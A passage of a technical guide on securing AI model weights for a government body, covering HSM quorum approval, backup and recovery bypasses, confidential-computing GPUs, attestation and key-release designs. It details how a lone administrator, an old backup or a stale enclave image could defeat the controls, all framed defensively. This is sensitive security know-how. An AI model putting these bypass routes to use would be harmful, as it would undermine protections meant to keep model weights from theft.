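In Azure, one administrator with access to key backups could get around the three-of-five rule by making a new copy of the recovery file, called the security domain. Microsoft explains in the documentation for its Azure cloud in China that a user with the Managed HSM Administrator role can download the security domain again with a new set of protecting keys. That user could create all the new key pairs and so meet any quorum alone. Microsoft warns that someone with a compromised security domain could build another HSM from it and use key backups to start decrypting data. It recommends alerts on such downloads and tighter control of the administrator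 role. Limiting the role matters more, because an alert may arrive after the administrator has already made the copy.

On an nShield, a separate Administrator Card Set controls recovery. By default, its holders can move keys from one Operator Card Set to a new one, which is useful when an approver loses a card. But a one-card administrative quorum would undermine a three-card operating quorum. The government body can require three administrator cards, or it can disable card-set replacement. It has to decide during initial setup, because it can't change this option later. Without replacement, the body could lose two of its five operator cards and still load the key, but losing a third would make the key permanently inaccessible.

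Entrust warns that replaced administrator cards still work with old copies of the system's data, including copies on backup tapes. If three former officials kept their cards and got an old tape, they could rebuild the system as it was. The body should therefore collect and erase the old cards as soon as it creates new ones.

Luna HSMs can copy keys to each other if they share a "domain" secret. Backing up or restoring a partition requires the Crypto Officer's PED keys and the domain's PED key. According to Thales' *MofN Secret Sharing (quorum or multi-person access control)*, the customer can split the domain secret in the same way as a role's secret. In Thales' *Cluster Backup and Restore*, the HSM requires one Crypto Officer credential for the backup and another for the partition that receives it. If the receiving partition's credential is on a single PED key, one person will control the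 restored wrapping key.

CloudHSM makes periodic backups of its users, keys and policies. AWS says that it cannot decrypt these backups, but that a customer can use one to create a new cluster with the same users and keys. A support article for the older tool recommends restoring a backup to undo a quorum value that someone turned on by mistake, which means a restore could also undo a quorum value that was set on purpose.

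The timing of the backup determines how serious this is. CloudHSM sets a key's quorum when it creates, imports or unwraps the key, so a backup shouldn't contain the wrapping key without its quorum. The quorum for administration may be set later, so an earlier backup can lack it. Suppose the body creates its wrapping key on Monday and requires three administrators to approve password changes from Wednesday. In a cluster restored from Tuesday's backup, one administrator could reset the approvers' passwords and might then be able to register new signing keys in their names. The body can avoid this by setting the administrative quorum before it creates the wrapping key.

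The four Securosys rules don't include one for backup. A buyer should ask who can copy a protected key to another HSM and whether the copy keeps the key's rules.

A firmware update can also change how an HSM checks approvals, so the body has to trust the maker's process for writing and signing firmware. On an nShield, the customer reloads the system's main key after an upgrade the same way as on a replacement HSM. The body could ask the quorum to approve each update, as it would for a change to the enclave's code.

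### What FIPS 140-3 Level 3 certifies

FIPS 140-3 is the US government's security standard for devices and software that perform cryptography. Laboratories test products against it, and Level 3 is the second highest of its four levels. Level 3 includes requirements for resisting physical tampering, identifying the people who operate the device, and protecting secret keys that enter or leave it. These requirements matter to the government body because the device's operator has physical access to the building.

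The standard doesn't require the owner to set up a three-of-five rule. nShield HSMs follow the Level 2 rules for roles and services by default, but the customer can choose Level 3. Entrust says Level 3 mode blocks the import or export of private and symmetric keys in readable form. It also requires a card to authorize creating keys, creating card sets or erasing cards. Any one card from an existing set is enough, so Level 3 mode doesn't create a quorum by itself. Azure Managed HSM also has Level 3 validation, but its quorum controls only recovery.

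A certificate applies to particular versions of a product, so an owner may have to choose between installing an urgent security fix and staying on certified firmware. In July 2026 Entrust listed firmware versions 13.2 and 13.4 of its nShield 5s under FIPS 140-3 and described version 13.7 as upcoming. It listed two other models under the older FIPS 140-2.

Manufacturers' summaries can also be unclear about certification. Securosys claims FIPS 140-3 Level 3 certification in the main text of a product description, but the Q&A below it lists FIPS 140-2 Level 3 and describes 140-3 as "in process". A buyer should look up the certificate for the exact model and firmware version.

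### Setting up the quorum and testing each step

The government body should do the setup with a dummy weight key, so that a failed test doesn't expose the real one. Whenever it tests that the HSM refuses two approvals, it should also check that the HSM accepts three. Otherwise the refusal might come from a wrong password or a broken connection.

1. Set the quorum for administration before creating any key. On CloudHSM, this means setting the value for changes to the quorum to three, and then the value for managing users. AWS requires the user value to be no higher than the other. To test it, ask two administrators to approve a new user. The HSM should refuse until a third approves.

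2. Enroll the five approvers. Each should create a credential on a personal device in front of a witness, so that nobody else ever holds it. Securosys supplies a function that signs approvals with a raw private key, but warns that it is only for testing. To test this step, submit one approver's credential twice along with a second approver's. The HSM should count two people. Thales states that a Luna also rejects a copy of a share that someone has already presented.

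3. Fix the rules for recovery. Depending on the product, the body sets the number of administrator cards, splits the domain secret or restricts the administrator role. Then two people should try to recover a key or replace a card set. On Azure, the test is whether one administrator can download the security domain again. That attempt will succeed, so the body should check how quickly the alert reaches someone outside the administrator's control.

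4. Create the wrapping key inside the HSM, with its quorum and its permitted operations. It should be able to unwrap but have no other ability that the key-release design doesn't need. On an nShield, the body should also turn on logging of key use at this point, because the default log records the presentation of cards but not each use of a key. To test the settings, read them back and look for a zero or an empty rule. Then log in as one user and try to decrypt with the key, change its attributes and export it.

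5. Encrypt the dummy weight key and request its release. Start with two approvals, which should fail, and then use three. Next, submit the same three approvals again, use them for a different key, and use them after the time limit. On CloudHSM, the tester should also try changing the new key's quorum value after the approvers have signed. If the HSM accepts any of these, the approvals cover more than the approvers intended. In the Common Criteria mode of some nShield models, a customer can limit how many times certain keys work after each authorization, and a limit of one would stop a second use.

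6. Make a backup and restore it to a spare HSM. The spare should also refuse two approvals. The body should then restore the oldest backup that still exists and try the same request. If that copy has weaker rules, the body should delete it. AWS's *How do I restore a CloudHSM cluster from a previous backup?* notes that CloudHSM also makes a backup whenever a customer deletes an HSM, so the list may be longer than the regular schedule suggests.

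7. Restart the HSM and request the key without any approvers present. If the request succeeds, the HSM or an application has kept the earlier login. The body should repeat this test after every firmware update, along with the attempts that used two approvals.

8. Replace one approver. The former approver's card or signing key should stop working on the main HSM, on the spare and with every remaining backup. The body should also check that it hasn't disabled anyone by accident. On CloudHSM, AWS warns that changing the password of an approver who uses multi-factor authentication also removes that person's registration as an approver. If this happened to three of the five, the quorum could not meet until one of them registered again.

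After these tests, the body can encrypt the real weight key under the wrapping key and destroy every readable copy.

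## Sealing model weights to an approved server and GPU

The quorum now controls the wrapping key. The next step is to deliver the weight key in a form that only an approved program on approved hardware can use. Engineers often call this "sealing" the weights, whether they derive a key from one particular chip or send a key to any server that passes attestation. The choice of method determines whether the approvers keep any control after the model first loads.

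### Deriving the key from a chip or sending it to a server

In strict sealing, the processor makes the key itself. Its manufacturer has fused a secret into the chip that no software can read. When a program requests its sealing key, the processor computes

key = KDF(chip secret, measurement)

where KDF is a key derivation function, which mixes its inputs so that nobody can work backwards from the key. The same program on the same chip always receives the same key. A different chip or a modified program produces an unrelated key, so an encrypted disk is useless in any other machine.

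Sealing data with a key derived from the processor and the program's measurement works well for small secrets but badly for a 400 GB model. Each server would need its own encrypted copy, which would become unreadable if the processor failed. Every security update would change the measurement, so the old program would have to pass the weights to the new one before being shut down. The owner couldn't revoke the access of an old program with a known flaw, because the program could derive its key for as long as somebody kept the chip and the file. The biggest problem for the government body is that the operator could restart the model at any time without any approver taking part.

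Attested key release stores the key outside the server. Any server that presents acceptable evidence can receive the key, so the body can run ten servers from one encrypted file and replace a broken server the same day. To update the program, the body adds a new measurement to the verifier's list. It can also refuse the next key release. But the key service becomes a target for attackers, and no server can restart while the service is down.

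A server could also combine the methods by receiving the weight key once, with quorum approval, and then sealing it locally for later restarts. This would be convenient during an outage, but no later restart would need the quorum's approval. The approving body should therefore check that the approved program never stores the weight key.

### Encrypting the weights and building the image

The body encrypts the weights on a machine it trusts before the operator receives them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe a stricter arrangement for the most dangerous models, in which training also runs inside a TEE so even the developer never holds a readable copy.

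AES-GCM is a common choice of cipher, and it adds a tag to the ciphertext so that the recipient can detect any change. One AES-GCM message can hold at most about 69 GB, so a 400 GB model needs at least six. Splitting the model into thousands of smaller pieces is more practical, because the server can decrypt them in parallel. Each piece needs its own initialization vector (IV), a number that must never repeat under the same key. If two pieces share an IV, anyone who has both ciphertexts can learn how the original data differ. The tag should also cover each piece's position in the file, or the operator could swap pieces without detection.

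Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that model weights are large enough to approach a cipher's usage limits, especially if several models share one key. The body can avoid this by creating a new weight key for each version of the model. This also limits each approval to one version, since unwrapping that version's key doesn't decrypt any other. The HSM wraps each new key, and the body stores the wrapped key beside the encrypted weights.

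The body then builds the enclave image, from which the confidential VM will start. It contains an operating system, the GPU driver, a loader that fetches and decrypts the weights, and the program that serves requests. Anyone who obtains the image can reverse-engineer it, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic say it must contain no secrets. They also recommend a loader that works with many models. The image then changes less often and the approvers have fewer reviews to do, but its measurement no longer identifies the model, so the weight key has to identify it instead.

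The measurement must cover everything that could affect the weights. A processor measures the memory the VM starts from, which may include only the firmware and the kernel. In that case, the kernel has to check the disk against a hash that is itself part of the measurement. Otherwise, the operator could replace the serving program on the disk without changing the measurement.

### Matching the program to its source code

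The loader must be able to decrypt the weights, so no hardware rule can stop it from also sending them elsewhere. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party with a stake to be able to audit the source code. The model owner and service provider could share the code privately or publish it so that users can check it too. An auditor would look for any route by which weights could leave the enclave, such as a network connection or a log file.

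A clean audit doesn't help if the program that runs was built from different code. Someone who breaks into the build server can add code after the audit, and so can a party that controls the build, even if it seems honest. If the model's developer compiles the image alone, the government body can't be sure that the image doesn't copy its documents.

A reproducible build addresses this problem by always producing the same file from the same source, so two parties can compile the source on separate machines and compare hashes. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that building an image often takes three steps: compiling the program, packing it into a container and turning the container into an enclave image. All three must be reproducible, because even a packaging tool that writes the current time into the image changes the hash.

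The government body could ask two of its approvers' institutions to each build every release, and it could add the measurement to the verifier's list only if their results match. Approvers who rely on one engineer to read the code would then at least know that the image matches the code the engineer read. If the build can't be made reproducible, specialists can use binary-analysis tools to compare the compiled program with its source, or the body can use an image that a third party has already built and checked. Both alternatives require more trust in someone else's judgment.

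Two matching builds can still contain the same malware if both teams used the same infected compiler. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 security talk about a setup process that downloaded enclave build tools over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have altered them. They advise starting from an empty container and adding only what the loader needs. On a GPU server, that still includes NVIDIA's software, and auditors can't read the source code for parts of it, though they can confirm that the files are the ones NVIDIA released.

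### Inside a confidential-computing GPU

The operator starts the confidential VM from the approved image, assigns the GPUs to it and switches each GPU into confidential mode, which takes effect at the GPU's next reset. The body doesn't have to trust the operator to do this correctly, because the attestation evidence will show whether the image or mode is wrong.

That evidence depends on a private signing key that NVIDIA burns into each GPU during manufacturing. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, software, firmware and the host can never access the key. NVIDIA publishes few details of what happens next, but Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) reconstructed much of it for the H100 in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* by modifying NVIDIA's open-source driver, intercepting its messages and comparing the results with NVIDIA's patents.

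As the GPU starts, each stage checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware for the next stage. An old version with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so the GPU also records a hash of each component. It combines its fused secret with measurements of the firmware to derive an attestation key, much as a processor derives a key in strict sealing. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which signs the GPU's reports. A chain of five certificates leads from the attestation key to NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, so a compromised driver can't substitute a false one.

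The operator can record traffic between the GPU and the confidential VM, so their software uses a Diffie–Hellman exchange to compute a shared secret that an eavesdropper cannot compute, even after seeing every message. The software then derives separate keys from that secret for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues counted 44 of these keys on an H100, including 32 for the engines that copy data in bulk.

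The GPU can't read the VM's private memory, so the weights reach it through a staging buffer, an area of ordinary memory that the host can also read. For each piece of the model, the VM:

1. decrypts the piece with the weight key, inside its own protected memory;
2. encrypts it again with a session key and writes it to the staging buffer;
3. tells the GPU to fetch it, check it and decrypt it into protected GPU memory.

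The operator sees only ciphertext in the buffer. Both ends also count messages and use the count as the IV, according to the NVIDIA white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). If the operator records a message and resends it, the counts no longer match and decryption fails.

The GPU never receives the weight key. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an alternative in which the accelerator receives the key directly and the processor only passes on ciphertext, so the processor would not need a TEE. NVIDIA's GPUs require a confidential VM, however, so a serious flaw in either the processor or the GPU could expose the weights.

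Once the weights are in the GPU, a firewall blocks the host from the protected region of memory, which can be about 90% of the total. Programs that run in this region can't write outside it, and the copy engines encrypt any data that leaves. The H100 doesn't encrypt data inside the region and relies on these access controls to protect it, so NVIDIA's threat model excludes an attacker who opens the chip package and probes the memory.

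Gu and colleagues tested part of the firewall from the host by reading the GPU's entire 16 MB control register space, which took about 4.2 million reads. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads returned values. With it on, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 registers still returned other values. NVIDIA doesn't document what most of these registers do, and the researchers asked it to explain why they must stay visible.

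They also found that the driver encrypts the contents of its commands to the GPU's system processor but leaves most of the metadata readable. The operator can therefore see when commands run and might be able to reorder, repeat or drop some. How long certain transfers took also revealed something about their size. None of these leaks exposed weights, and the researchers reported them to NVIDIA.

Their biggest gap concerns CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on GPUs, which moves the weights. They marked its security as unknown because its main driver is closed-source. In an earlier version of the study, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) intercepted CUDA's encryption calls and saw it fetch the keys for bulk copies. This is some indirect evidence that CUDA encrypts the weights as NVIDIA describes, but an outsider can't confirm that it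 does so every time.

### Running one model on several GPUs

An H100 has 80 GB of memory. If 90% of that is protected, each GPU can hold 72 GB, so a 400 GB model needs at least six. For every word the model produces, the GPUs must exchange intermediate results over NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. How that connection is protected depends on the hardware generation.

| Generation | GPUs in one protected environment | Traffic between GPUs | Traffic between processor and GPU |
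|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100, H200) | One, or all eight in a server | Not encrypted | Encrypted, through staging buffers |
| Blackwell (HGX B200, B300) | Up to eight | Encrypted | Encrypted, through staging buffers or directly |
| Rubin (Vera Rubin NVL72) | 72, with 36 processors | Encrypted | Encrypted |

On Hopper, Protected PCIe mode assigns eight GPUs and the four switches connecting them to a single confidential VM. NVIDIA includes the switches in the attestation, but data crosses NVLink unencrypted, so the owner has to trust that nobody taps the connections inside the server. NVIDIA's release notes (2025) restrict the mode to air-cooled servers in which one VM receives all eight GPUs. Protected PCIe also can't replace its session keys while the VM is running. If the IVs run out, the application crashes, and the VM has to restart to get new keys. Under the government body's rules,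 each restart would need three approvals.

Blackwell GPUs have dedicated circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic at close to full speed, but software support came later. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described confidential VMs with up to eight Blackwell GPUs, while that month's NVIDIA release notes listed support for only one. In the developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user later reported that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with the 590 driver. NVIDIA now lists the HGX B200 and B300 as supporting up to eight GPUs with NVLink encryption.

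Blackwell can also work without staging buffers. The processor and GPU encrypt data on the connection between them, and the GPU can access the VM's private memory. This needs a compatible processor, firmware and driver, and in 2025 Nertney and Mandakolathur still described it as a future option. Buyers should ask which method a server uses, since it affects both speed and how much software handles the weights.

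Rubin extends the protection to a whole rack. NVIDIA describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as one security domain covering 72 GPUs, 36 CPUs and their connections, and VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every bus. The government body doesn't need a rack for a 400 GB model, because an eight-GPU Blackwell server would be enough. Unlike a Hopper server, it would also encrypt NVLink traffic.

Support also depends on how the owner packages the program. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the first general release of its container design list single H100 and H200 GPUs and the eight-GPU H100 mode. The body should check the exact GPU, driver, firmware and deployment type against NVIDIA's current list before ordering a server.

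### From a fresh nonce to a released key

After the VM starts, it creates a temporary key pair and contacts the verifier. The verifier replies with a nonce, a random number it has never used before. The VM asks the processor for a signed report that includes a hash of the nonce and the temporary public key. It also requests a report with the same nonce from each GPU and switch, so an eight-GPU Hopper server with four switches produces 13 reports in total. The nonce shows that the reports are new, because a report recorded earlier could not contain it.

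Eight genuine GPU reports don't prove that the GPUs are in this server. The operator could forward reports from protected GPUs elsewhere while the VM sends its data to unprotected ones. The approved image prevents this by collecting each report over the encrypted session that will later carry the weights. The processor's measurement shows that the approved image is running, so the GPU reports can be trusted only if that measurement can.

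The verifier then traces the signatures back to the manufacturers, checks for revoked certificates, and compares the measurements with its reference values. Each H100 GPU report contains 64 records for this comparison. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* lists the grounds for rejection: stale evidence, unexpected firmware, an unexpected VM image, disabled security features, revoked certificates or related data, and a GPU in an unapproved state.

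Debugging modes need particular care. NVIDIA's GPUs have one for developers that keeps encryption on but exposes performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. In normal confidential mode, the driver accepts no work until software in the VM, or a user, sets a "ready" flag. In the debugging mode, the flag is already set even though attestation fails, so a program that checked only the flag would accept the GPU. For processor enclaves, Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if an enclave can obtain the key in debug mode, someone can probably also decrypt the weights outside the enclave.

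The owner can check the GPU reports itself or send them to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service. Using the service saves work, but no server can restart while the service is unreachable. An owner who runs the checks still needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation data. Either way, the owner has to trust NVIDIA, because every GPU report is verified against NVIDIA's root certificate.

If every check passes, the key service encrypts the weight key with the VM's temporary public key and sends it. The VM decrypts the key, loads the weights and begins to accept requests. If the verifier can't complete a check, the service has to refuse to send the key, because an operator could otherwise get it by cutting the connection to the revocation service. NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* requires refusal for mismatches in the evidence, the reference values or the policy.

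These steps don't show whether the approvers agreed. A GPU's report covers its identity, firmware and settings, so it would be the same if all five approvers had refused. The GPU doesn't store a list of approvers or check their signatures. The ready flag doesn't show approval either, because the software that sets it has only checked the hardware.

### Where to put the key service

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places to run the service that releases the key. The most convenient is the cloud provider's own key-management service, in the model owner's account on the cloud that runs the model. Some of these services can already check an enclave's attestation. But the encryption is meant to keep the weights from the provider, which has physical and network access to the service holding the key. An intruder in the owner's account could also edit the release policy.

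The owner can instead run a key service on its own machine, either in another cloud or in its own building. This keeps the keys away from the company that runs the model, but the owner has to protect them, secure a connection over an outside network, and run software that checks attestation correctly. A mistake in that software could be as harmful as a stolen key, because the service might accept a forged report from a malicious program.

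The third place to keep the key is inside the enclave that runs the model. The enclave generates the key, and the key never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that the two highest security levels in RAND's 2024 report effectively require this arrangement. Storing the key is difficult because some VM-based enclaves lose everything when they stop and cannot reliably recreate a secret. The owner could keep one running permanently with the key in its encrypted memory, but a power failure would destroy the key, so the owner would need several such enclaves at different sites.

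For the government body, a key service on its own premises fits best, because it can connect directly to the HSM that enforces the three-of-five rule. A service inside the enclave would have to count approvals in software, on a machine that the operator controls and can restart. This choice may not satisfy RAND's top levels as Pattern Labs and Anthropic read them, because the wrapping key would be in an HSM rather than in the TEE. A body that must meet those levels should settle this with its assessor before buying equipment.

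Wherever the service is, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every decryption. For particularly risky models, they suggest connecting the service only when a server has to load the weights. If the government body restarts its server once a week and connects the service for half an hour, an attacker can reach it 0.3% of the time. This causes little disruption when restarts are planned, but after a crash at night the model stays down until somebody arrives to connect the service. An attacker who already controls the network could also wait for the weekly window, so the service still needs its other defenses.

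### Withdrawing approval from old images

An attacker can steal the model even when encryption and attestation work as designed, if the verifier still accepts an old enclave image with a known flaw. Suppose the body finds a flaw in the loader that lets an attacker run his own code inside the enclave. It builds a corrected image, adds the new measurement to the verifier's list and restarts the server, but leaves the old measurement on the list. The attacker can then start the old image on genuine hardware, pass attestation, receive the weight key and use the flaw to copy it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

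The body must therefore remove a measurement as soon as it learns of a serious flaw. The same applies to old processor and GPU firmware, which still has a valid manufacturer's signature. Removing a measurement can require fewer approvers than adding one, because removal can stop the model but can't expose it. The body could let any one approver remove a measurement but require four to add one. A dishonest approver could then take the model offline, so the body would need a quick way to reverse an unjustified removal.

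Removing a measurement from the approved list doesn't affect a server that already has the key. NVIDIA says attestation is typically a one-time event at startup, so a flawed program can keep running for months after the verifier would have rejected it. Someone has to shut it down. NVIDIA's release notes recommend regular attestation, which would at least reveal that the old image is still running. The body should also take images off the list when it replaces them for ordinary reasons, since researchers may find flaws in them later, when nobody is watching the list.

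### NVIDIA's design for customers' own servers

In 2026 NVIDIA published a reference architecture for running proprietary models on a customer's virtual machines. NVIDIA says the model's provider keeps control of the encrypted model and its keys, while the customer controls which inputs, outputs and usage data leave the system.

The release procedure is close to the one Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe. The provider builds and signs the VM image, encrypts the model and writes the release policy. The customer's platform operator configures the hardware and starts the VM. A verifier checks fresh evidence from the processor, the GPUs and the image. A key broker then confirms the verifier's result and the requester's identity, and releases the key.

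The two designs differ in who holds the key. In NVIDIA's procedure, the provider loads its keys and policy into an on-premises key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if anyone but the model's owner controls the key service, and only software rules protect it, the host can technically decrypt the weights. If the customer's administrators run the service on an ordinary server, the provider must again trust them to be honest. An HSM that the provider administers remotely would reduce this risk. The government body faces less of this risk because it owns both the model and the key service, and its main concern is the operator.

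They also differ over the image. In NVIDIA's procedure the provider builds it, so by Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reasoning the customer can't be sure what the program does with the customer's data. A government body that licensed a model this way should insist on source code that it can audit and use to rebuild the image, because the signature shows only that the image came from the provider.

NVIDIA also requires an audit log that records attestation and key release but excludes prompts, responses, weights, keys and customer data. Approvers could use a log like this to see when each server received the key.

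NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a similar design for containers that runs each group of containers in its own small protected VM. A key broker outside the server collects the evidence, has an attestation service check it and issues a token that the VM exchanges for the key. NVIDIA says this design doesn't protect against several things, including flaws in the approved program and an operator who refuses to run it. Connections between applications also need their own encryption. NVIDIA's current product page lists a third form, confidential bare metal, for model owners who want to operate dedicated machines themselves without trusting the infrastructure provider.

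NVIDIA lets owners replace its components with any system that produces equivalent evidence, enforces equivalent policy and keeps the same trust boundaries. The government body could therefore use its HSM as the key service and add a vote, which NVIDIA's published procedure doesn't include, to the key broker's checks.

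## Making key release require both approvals and attestation

The HSM counts approvals and the verifier checks the server, but running one check after the other can release the key to a server nobody approved. Suppose three approvers agree that the government body may run its model on a particular server. The operator then starts a second server from the same approved image and asks for the key. The approvals and the attestation are both genuine, so both checks pass.

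The approvals and the attestation must therefore refer to the same enclave. The enclave's temporary public key can link them, because every enclave creates a new one when it starts. The attestation certifies that public key, the approvers sign a statement that identifies it, and the HSM or key service encrypts the weight key with that public key only.

### What the approvers sign

For the government body, the approval statement needs six fields.

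| Field | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | Hash of the weights of the translation model | Approvals for one model could release another |
| Image measurement | Hash of release 14 of the enclave image | The operator could start an older image with a known flaw |
| Enclave public key | The key that this VM created at 9:00 | An attacker could receive the weight key on his own machine |
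| Purpose | Translating documents, task list 3 | The serving program would not know which requests to refuse |
| Expiry | Release by 10:00 today, stop by 10:00 tomorrow | An approval from last year would still work |
| Nonce | A random number that the HSM has never issued before | One set of approvals could release the key repeatedly |

The purpose refers to a task list that the serving program can enforce. An HSM can't process 400 GB of weights to check the model hash, so when the body wraps a weight key, it can use a cipher mode that also protects a label, and put the hash in that label. The HSM compares the label with the statement before releasing the key, and the enclave recomputes the hash as it loads the weights.

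A hash identifies a model but doesn't show how it behaves. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a way to link a model's hash to test results. A model developer and an auditor each encrypt their material to an attested enclave, which runs the auditor's tests on the model. The enclave publishes an attestation that links the hashes of the model and the audit to the result. An approver could ask for such a result before signing. It would have to cover the same version of the weights that is being approved, since storing them at lower precision changes the hash.

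A well-designed statement doesn't help if the approvers' screens show them something else. In February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit after its approvers signed a different transaction from the one on their screens. Adding more approvers gives little protection against such an attack if they all rely on the same display.

Each of the government body's approvers should therefore have a separate device that reads the statement itself and shows its fields before signing. People can't reliably compare 64-character hashes by eye, so the device should compare the measurement with one the approver's own institution has computed. Turnkey, a company that manages cryptographic keys in enclaves, follows a similar practice. Its *Quorum deployments* says that operators build each new release themselves and compare the result with the enclave's attestation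 before they contribute their parts of a key.

### Design A: approvers check the attestation, and the HSM counts

In the simplest design, the server sends its attestation to all five approvers. Each approver checks it on a personal computer, and any three can then authorize the HSM to encrypt the weight key under the enclave's public key. The HSM needs no GPU-specific logic.

CloudHSM can perform the encryption step with a command, described in AWS's *Wrap a key with RSA-PKCS using CloudHSM CLI*, that exports a key encrypted under an RSA public key. As with CloudHSM's other exports, the public key needs approval only if it has its own quorum. The tokens in AWS's older tool have a field for one key handle, so a token for the weight key would not identify the recipient. If the newer tokens are similar, the user who owns the weight key could collect three honest approvals and then export the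 key encrypted under his own public key.

As a partial remedy, AWS lets a customer permanently restrict a key so that the HSM exports it only when encrypted under a key that an administrator has marked as trusted. The dishonest user would then need an administrator's help. However, AWS's 2025 list of administrative operations under quorum control doesn't include marking a key as trusted, so a single administrator could probably mark the dishonest user's key. An administrator would also have to mark a new key for every honest release.

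A CloudHSM key with a quorum of three must belong to one user and be shared with at least two others, and AWS notes that users who share a key can use it in cryptographic operations. If the weight key's settings permit decryption, an approver could use the HSM to decrypt pieces of the model. The body should turn that permission off. The enclave can still decrypt the model, because the HSM's settings don't apply to a key that has left the HSM.

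The HSM in this design never receives the attestation, so it will export the key to any machine that three approvers accept. Three dishonest approvers could send the key to a laptop, and three honest ones could do so by mistake if an attacker has tampered with the program they use to check the attestation. That makes the program's supplier the weakest party. If all five approvers use the same program and there is a 1% chance that an attacker has tampered with it, the chance of a wrongful release is at least 1%. Using two or three independently written programs would reduce this risk.

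### Design B: one service checks approvals and attestation

A key service could check both the approvals and the attestation itself, either inside its own TEE or as custom code in a programmable HSM. Entrust and Thales both sell HSMs that can run a customer's code. Three dishonest approvers could no longer send the key to a laptop, because a laptop would fail attestation.

The service needs much more code than counting signatures would, because it also has to check the attestation reports from the processor and every GPU. Custom code may take an HSM outside its certified configuration, so a buyer should ask the manufacturer whether it does.

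The government body can keep most of this code out of the HSM by having a separate verifier examine the GPU reports and sign a short result containing the measurement, the enclave's public key and the nonce. The HSM then only has to check four signatures, three from approvers and one from the verifier, and confirm that the documents agree. An attacker who controls the verifier cannot obtain the key without three approvals, and dishonest approvers can release it only to a server that the verifier accepts.

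A key service in a TEE has a different weakness, which is that the operator controls its disk and could restart it with an old copy of its data. The service would then have no record of the approvals it had accepted since that copy was made, or of the images and approvers the body had removed. Encrypting the disk doesn't prevent this, because an old encrypted copy is still valid. An HSM can avoid the problem by keeping its record in tamper-resistant memory. Alternatively, several copies of the service could run under different operators and compare their records.

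In *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for AI systems that use processor and GPU TEEs, a Configuration and Attestation Service stores the policies, checks the evidence and delivers the decryption keys. The whole system's security depends on this service. *EnclaveX* gives secrets only to an attested program within the confidential VM, because someone with administrator rights inside the VM could otherwise read them. The government body could get some of the same protection by building a VM image that nobody can log in to.

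The main danger in this design comes from anyone who can change the service's code or policy. A single developer who holds the signing key for the HSM's custom code could install a version that ignores the approvals.

### Design C: each approver sends a share to the enclave

The body could also divide the weight key among the approvers. Each approver checks the attestation and encrypts their share to the enclave's public key. Once the enclave has three shares, it rebuilds the weight key, so no HSM or key service has to store the whole key.

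Turnkey has built a system of this kind called *QuorumOS*, a minimal operating system for enclaves. Turnkey's *Manifest sets and share sets* explains how two groups of people control it. A "manifest set" approves a document that specifies the enclave image, the program and its settings, and the members of both groups. A "share set" holds shares of the key. In Turnkey's example, two of three engineers approve the code, and two of three members of the security team then release the key.

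The attestation contains a hash of the approved document and the enclave's temporary public key. Members of the share set check both before they send their shares, and QuorumOS does not start if the document has too few signatures. Separating the groups also means that people who can read code can review it while others guard the key.

The government body should turn off a Turnkey feature that lets a running enclave check a new enclave's attestation and pass it the key without any share holder taking part. According to *qos_core 0.7.0*, the documentation for the system's core software, the running enclave also checks an identifier tied to the owner's AWS organization, so a stranger can't get the key by copying the setup. The feature helps a company that adds servers during busy hours, but here it would let the operator start a second server that only the code reviewers had approved.

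Turnkey warns that customers who don't specify a share set get one meant for development. It can host the approvers' keys in its own enclaves, which keeps readable shares off their laptops. But if all five approvers chose this option, the quorum would depend on Turnkey's systems as well as on the approvers' judgment.

The main weakness here is that any three share holders can combine their shares on an ordinary computer and recover the key without attestation or a log entry. A former approver may have kept a copy of a share, and issuing new shares of the same key doesn't cancel the old ones. The body would have to re-encrypt the model under a new key, and even then the old shares could unlock old copies of the encrypted file.

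| | A: approvers check, HSM counts | B: service checks both | C: approvers send shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enforces the count | The HSM | The service or programmable HSM | The mathematics of secret sharing |
| What checks the attestation | Each approver's software | The service, or a verifier it relies on | Each approver's software |
| What three dishonest approvers can do | Export the key to any machine, though the HSM may log it | Release the key only to an approved image | Rebuild the key anywhere without a record |
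| Weakest party | The supplier of the approvers' checking software | Anyone who can change the service's code or policy | The share holders, including former ones |
| How to replace an approver | Change the HSM's list | Change the service's list | Encrypt the model under a new key |

Design B with a programmable HSM and a separate verifier suits the government body best. The body worries most about an official who can pressure several approvers, and only this design keeps the key inside approved code when three of them give in. But it requires the most custom software, so a small organization that trusts its approvers might reasonably choose design A.

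### One release, message by message

Suppose the government body has built design B this way. An ordinary server, called the key service, relays messages between the other machines but never receives a readable key. The operator starts the confidential VM at 9:00.

1. **VM to key service.** The VM creates a temporary key pair and asks for the translation model.

2. **HSM to VM.** The HSM issues a new nonce and records it. The key service passes it on.

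3. **VM to verifier.** The VM sends a processor report containing a hash of the nonce and its public key. It adds a report with the same nonce from each GPU and, on a Hopper server, each switch.

4. **Verifier to key service.** The verifier finds that the image is release 14 and that all the hardware is in an approved state. It signs a result with the measurement, the public key and the nonce.

5. **Key service to approvers.** All five receive the draft approval statement, the verifier's result and the original reports.

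6. **Approvers to key service.** Each approver's device checks the evidence again and displays the six fields. One approver signs at 9:12, another at 9:20 and a third at 9:31. The other two are in meetings.

7. **Key service to HSM.** The key service submits the statement, the three signatures, the verifier's result and the wrapped weight key.

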